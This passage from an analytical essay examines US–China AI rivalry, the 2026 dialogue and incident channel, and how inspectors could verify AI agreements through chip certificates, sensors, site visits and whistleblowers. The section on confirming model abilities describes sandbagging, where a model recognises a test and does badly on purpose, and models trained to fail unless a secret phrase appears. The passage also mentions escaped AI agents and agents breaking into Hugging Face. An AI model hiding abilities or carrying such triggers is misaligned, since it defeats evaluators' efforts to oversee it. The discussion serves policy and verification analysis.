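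Uncertainty alone can also cause wars. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how dangerous this uncertainty is. Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to misjudge one another in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, and that faster, more visible progress could be safer. Fearon, another contributor, thinks that AGI will not let a state reliably destroy or block a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, partly because nobody could test such an attack realistically. If he is right, a decisive lead over a nuclear power is close to impossible. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. He advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military, but admits that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate to attract investment.

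### Making a lead less dangerous

In *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen also recommend restraint, but use the word to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more investment at home. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, because American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack.

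Such a policy would help America's reputation somewhat, because a government that had withdrawn from distant conflicts might seem less likely to use a decisive lead. But the power-shift problem remains, since a state can be modest abroad while it is weak and turn aggressive once it is dominant. CSIS also wants the United States to aim for global leadership in AI, with lighter regulation and more drones in place of soldiers. A Chinese planner might see fewer American bases but a faster American AI programme, and worry more about the programme. The essay says that overseas raids and threats to seize land marked the first year of President Trump's second term, and a rival is likely to notice those before any new doctrine. Mueller argues more generally that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences believe actions over words.

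Another approach is to make promises matter less. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would add better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling behind, and above all resilience, meaning protected infrastructure, stronger cybersecurity and a society that can keep working through disruption.

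In the model, resilience reduces what B stands to lose. If *V*<sub>B</sub> falls from 40 to 20, B can tolerate a 50 per cent chance of American abuse before it attacks. If B can also retaliate after an American attack, it can impose the penalty *m* itself, whoever is president. Mazarr sees this as the true lesson of the Cold War, when each side's ability to strike back kept the peace.

He also expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one state becomes dominant. Delaney similarly notes that the gap between the two countries matters more than when one of them reaches superintelligence. Gradual progress would help a restrained state, because it could use each new capability moderately while its rival watched. An aggressive state could behave well over the same period while waiting for a larger lead, but it would gain nothing by waiting if a decisive lead never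 came.

Rewards can also help, and Mueller suggests that they work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour. If peace brought B trade or technology worth 5 for as long as America kept its word, B would wait unless the chance of abuse was above one in three. Mueller's examples include joint AI development by American and Chinese firms, though sharing technology would also strengthen a rival.

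Resilience reassures a rival only if the rival is the one that has it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt, which would discourage an attack. But if the leader hides and fortifies its data centres, the rival loses a means of punishing a broken promise. Protecting Chinese hospitals and power stations from American cyberattacks would reassure Beijing far more than protecting American data centres would.

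## What inspection can confirm

A state's promise to hold back reassures its rival far more if the rival can check it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious accidents. Neither step involves inspection, so for now each government has to judge the other mainly by what it says and does in public.

### The dialogue and the alert channel

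The United States and China had tried to talk about AI before. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that China naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". That November, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's announcement that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

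The September agreement came from President Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which nearly match. Each describes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's English text kept "AI". The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be cautious about any agreement that only one side reports.

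A more important agreement has this problem. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (interview quoted in Frudd (2026), *Bessent*). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American government's broadcaster VOA, states that the leaders did not put this in any written statement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. Even Bessent's version does not define "major" or specify how much humans must take part, so an officer who approved every machine recommendation within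 two seconds would technically satisfy it.

The incident channel is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff it or what happens after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for alerting each other. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Frudd nor VOA mentions such an exchange in Shenzhen or a working alert channel.

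Once the channel exists, it could carry informative signals. If Washington told Beijing about an escaped American AI agent that Chinese defenders had not noticed, it would be disclosing an embarrassing incident it could have hidden. Beijing would learn very little from an alert about an incident already in the newspapers.

### Which signal Beijing should believe

On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. In Shenzhen he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Back in Washington he announced "joint guardrails" with China, then added that "whoever wins SI wins".

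These statements conflict less than they seem to. A hotline doesn't require anyone to slow down, and Bessent told CNBC that the race and the rule on military decisions were "two very different" matters. Beijing can reasonably believe that Washington both wants to hear about accidents and intends to keep racing.

On pace, Beijing should give "no brakes" more weight than "guardrails". Trump's words alone are weak evidence, because he has investors and voters to please and might say the same thing if he were privately willing to slow down. But his government's actions are consistent with them. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through foreign data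 centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect on the day the leaders met. It risked Chinese retaliation and some lost chip sales, which makes it better evidence than a remark to reporters, though a government hoping to negotiate a slowdown from a strong position might also have issued it.

A little evidence points the other way. Trump reportedly put off still tougher chip limits, saying that nobody would want to insult China just before a visit. That was a real concession, but he can withdraw it at any time. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that he also told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Taken literally, this assurance lapses when either man leaves office, which is an example of the type-shift problem.

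Bessent's statements are not fully reliable. Four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models.

Xi's statements deserve equal scrutiny. He called for human control without naming any model that China would limit or any activity that it would stop. His call also departs from what his officials said in Switzerland two years earlier. The events of 2026 may have changed their minds, but China is behind and would gain if the leading country became more cautious. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to talk about safety while continuing to build. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. That aim is hard to reconcile with a promise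 of human control, as is the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September.

China did issue one threat that outsiders can check. On 17 November its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the chip rule, and two days later the rule took effect. If China does nothing, its next warning will deserve less weight. But the ministry did not specify a measure or a date, so it can always say the response is still to come.

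### What an inspector would have to establish

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible agreements by whether the parties could check compliance. It makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work.

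| Agreement | Could states check it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The plan to exchange testing practices belongs in the first row. The incident channel is similar to the second row but more modest. The agreement on military decisions, the most striking promise from Shenzhen, falls in the last row, so inspectors could do the least to confirm it.

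Promises to pause or limit training belong in the third row. Harack and colleagues think states could check them within a few years of serious work beginning, if they installed special monitoring hardware in data centres and built one data centre that both sides had verified. There they could test each other's models without seeing each other's secrets.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, break the inspector's task into four questions:

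1. Did the developer use its chips for the work it declared?
2. Did that work obey the rules?
3. Did the developer also use its known data centres for something it did not declare?
4. Does it have other data centres that it did not declare?

A cheat has to deceive the inspector on only one of these questions and will choose the one where inspection is weakest. Suppose inspection would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time and a secret job in a known data centre 90 per cent of the time, but a hidden data centre only 40 per cent of the time. A cheat who chooses the hidden data centre is then caught about 40 per cent of the time, and raising the first figure to 99 per cent would not change that. The paper proposes several largely independent methods for each question, so a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced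 chips for several months.

### Monitoring the chips

The most direct method is to have AI chips record their own use. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved basic software. That software would record each job and issue a certificate, signed with a secret key stored in the chip, showing, for example, which code and data produced a given model. The inspector would compare the certificates with the developer's declaration. A second feature, Confidential Computing, would let the inspector test an encrypted model and learn only whether it passed.

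Together these would answer the first three questions. Dealing with hidden data centres would also require chips that stop working without regular permission. China might accept certificates but object to needing permission, since whoever grants it could shut down China's AI industry.

Someone trying to cheat would attack the chip's security or plant a flaw in its design before manufacture. A graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. If the protection failed, the developer's model could be stolen. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests with Anthropic and the group OpenMined, so part of the method works between parties that trust each other. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a hostile state. Replacing four million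 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Monitoring AI chips with separate sensors would avoid some of the difficulty of inspecting the chips themselves, because two rivals can examine a simple sensor together more easily than an advanced chip. A network tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts would check whether it fits the declared job. Other sensors would measure electrical power. Inspectors would also rerun random pieces of the declared training on trusted chips to see whether they got roughly the same result.

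If the declared jobs should use 60 per cent of a data centre's capacity and the power readings suggest 90, the declaration is incomplete. A developer could explain the gap by claiming that its software is inefficient, or invent a training record and design the data so that spot checks appear to confirm it. Even readings that nobody has falsified have a margin of error, and the same percentage can hide more chips in a larger data centre. In one with 100,000 chips, a margin of 5 per cent could hide 5,000, enough for a large-scale project as the RAND paper defines it.

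These devices create risks for honest developers too, since a tap handles sensitive data and might contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on an open design, take apart a random sample and keep the devices off the internet. Simple sensors could be added to existing equipment, but full coverage might take millions of them, and some problems in interpreting the readings remain unsolved. The strongest taps would need new networking hardware. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) returned to the subject in April, and its case was still about what new tools could do.

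### Inspectors, spies and whistleblowers

Older methods are closer to being ready for use. Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, and install cameras that show whether anybody has moved the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work at nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI.

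Inspectors can also track chips from the factory to the scrapyard by asking to see chips with randomly chosen serial numbers. If a state had diverted 2 per cent of its chips, a random check of 100 would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. But the check covers only registered chips. A cheating state would use smuggled chips or ones that predate the register, and might hide them underground or in a disguised building. Visits also show where chips are but reveal little about what they compute.

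The main secret these visits could expose is where a state's data centres are. A state that has heard its rival discuss sabotage may not want to hand over a list of them. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the same danger.

Intelligence agencies are a useful supplement to inspections. They need no permission and can look for any kind of violation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. But they have difficulty watching a rival's progress from outside, the same problem that weakens the threat of sabotage. Spies also respect no agreed limit on which secrets they take, and other countries cannot easily check what they report.

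Whistleblower programmes rely on the fact that large projects need many people. Employees would see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and regularly meet inspectors in person, so that no one would stand out for meeting one. Rewards and anonymity would encourage them to report. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. For both reports and interviews, the two sides would agree on a narrow list of questions to protect trade secrets. Such a programme needs no new technology, and Anthropic already has a related voluntary arrangement with its embedded evaluators.

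OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, and they decided independently, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would report it. If a government confined the secret to 20 carefully chosen people, the figure would fall to 18 per cent. In practice, their decisions would not be independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears. Automation could also lower the chance of a report, even without any plan to deceive, because a laboratory whose models do most of the research needs fewer people who could report it. Relying on insiders to report violations probably works better in the United States, where two dozen insiders spoke to Axios in November, than in China, where an engineer who reported a state project to foreigners could expect severe punishment.

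### Four claims in order of difficulty

| Claim | What would support it | How it could still be false or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A declared training run stayed under a limit | Certificates, power readings and a partial rerun | The developer continued the training elsewhere |
| A model lacks a certain ability | Tests of the model | The tests were weak, or the model hid the ability |
| Nobody is using a withheld model internally | A record of every job on every chip that could run it | A few chips were missing from the record |
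| No secret project exists | A search of everywhere it could be | The project was somewhere the inspectors did not look |

The first claim concerns one known training run, and the developer wants to help prove it. Inspectors can calculate how much computing the run required from the size of the model and the amount of data, then check whether the result matches the chips' records. But the claim covers only the declared run. A developer could stop that run just under the limit, copy the model to an undeclared data centre and continue training there without making any statement about the declared run false.

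A claim that a model lacks an ability is harder to confirm. One working cyberattack proves that a model can carry out cyberattacks, but a failed attempt does not prove that it cannot. The testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or left out basic techniques, as Anthropic did in some of its early tests. The model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended problems of evaluating models. A developer could also train a model to fail unless the request contained a secret phrase.

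Suppose half of all models like this one have the ability, and a good test reveals it in 60 per cent of those that do. A model that fails the test still has a 29 per cent chance of having the ability. Failing a second, equally good test with independent weaknesses would lower that to 14 per cent. But if the model failed the first test because it detected the test, it will probably fail the second for the same reason, and the tester will learn almost nothing new.

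Pledges to withhold a model raise the third claim, because the developer can still use the model internally. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running one copy for a small team takes far fewer. Power readings could miss that use, and few employees would need to know about it. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure chips could track it better if developers encrypted every copy of the model so that only monitored chips could open it. Even a perfect record would not always show why the model was used, since a safety tester and an ordinary programmer may send the same request. A promise to limit internal use would therefore be easier to check if it set a number, such as how many staff may use the model or how many hours it may run.

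The claim that no secret project exists is the hardest to confirm. Finding one hidden data centre disproves it, but no single visit can prove it. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. The burden falls on honest states too, because no particular building would show that they have nothing to hide. They can only open more and more places to inspection, including military ones, until the other side has no suspicions left or they lose patience themselves. A secret project to train a frontier model is somewhat easier to find than secret use of an existing one, because it needs far more chips and people.

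### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a secret project. Inspectors would miss such a project 30 per cent of the time and would never raise a false alarm. In 1,000 such cases, 200 rivals would have a secret project, and inspectors would miss 60 of them. The other 800 would have none, and all would receive clean reports. Of the 860 clean reports, 60 would be wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of a secret project from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

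The result depends heavily on what the government believed beforehand. If it had put the chance of a secret project at 50 per cent, the same report would lower it to 23 per cent, so two officials who started with different estimates could reasonably disagree about whether to relax. To lower the estimate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, inspectors would have to miss no more than about 4 per cent of secret projects.

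A second inspection helps if it can detect projects that the first would miss. Two independent inspections that each miss 30 per cent of hidden projects will together miss 9 per cent. If both find nothing, the chance that a hidden project exists falls to about 2 per cent. But if both rely on the same register of chips and the project uses unregistered ones, the second inspection adds no information. A government with a limited budget should therefore prefer one whistleblower programme and one set of power sensors to two sets of sensors.

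Real inspectors also raise false alarms, which can outnumber correct ones if cheating is rare, as in the earlier example of spies watching AI projects. Baker and colleagues recommend responding in steps, first asking for an explanation, then moving to closer inspection, temporarily halting the suspect data centre or imposing partial penalties.

They mention 90 per cent confidence as a level that an inspector might accept, and a clean report in the example gives 93 per cent. A government might reasonably accept the remaining 7 per cent risk, even with national survival at stake, because its alternatives to trusting the report are dangerous too.

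Suppose both states have agreed to pause, and one of them would lose 100 units if a secret project overtook it. Racing would avoid that danger but carry a 15 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use. The catastrophe would also mean a loss of 100, so the expected loss from racing is 15. Before the inspection, the government sees a 20 per cent chance of a secret project, which makes the expected loss from pausing 20, so it races. A clean report lowers that chance to 7 per cent and the expected loss to 7, so the government keeps the agreement. Raising both losses to 1,000 would not change this decision, because it depends on whether a secret project is more likely than a catastrophe from racing. A government that puts the risk of racing at only 5 per cent would still race after the clean report, unless it had better inspection or a better understanding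 of the danger. The example also understates the expected loss from racing, because a state that races may still lose the race.

A frightened government might consider attacking instead. In the earlier example of a preventive war, the weaker state attacked only if the chance of domination exceeded 25 per cent. If domination would be ten times as bad for it, that threshold falls to 2.5 per cent, and a remaining risk of 7 per cent looks like a reason for war. But the attack would hit the data centres the government knows about, and the project it fears, if it exists, is somewhere the inspectors never found.
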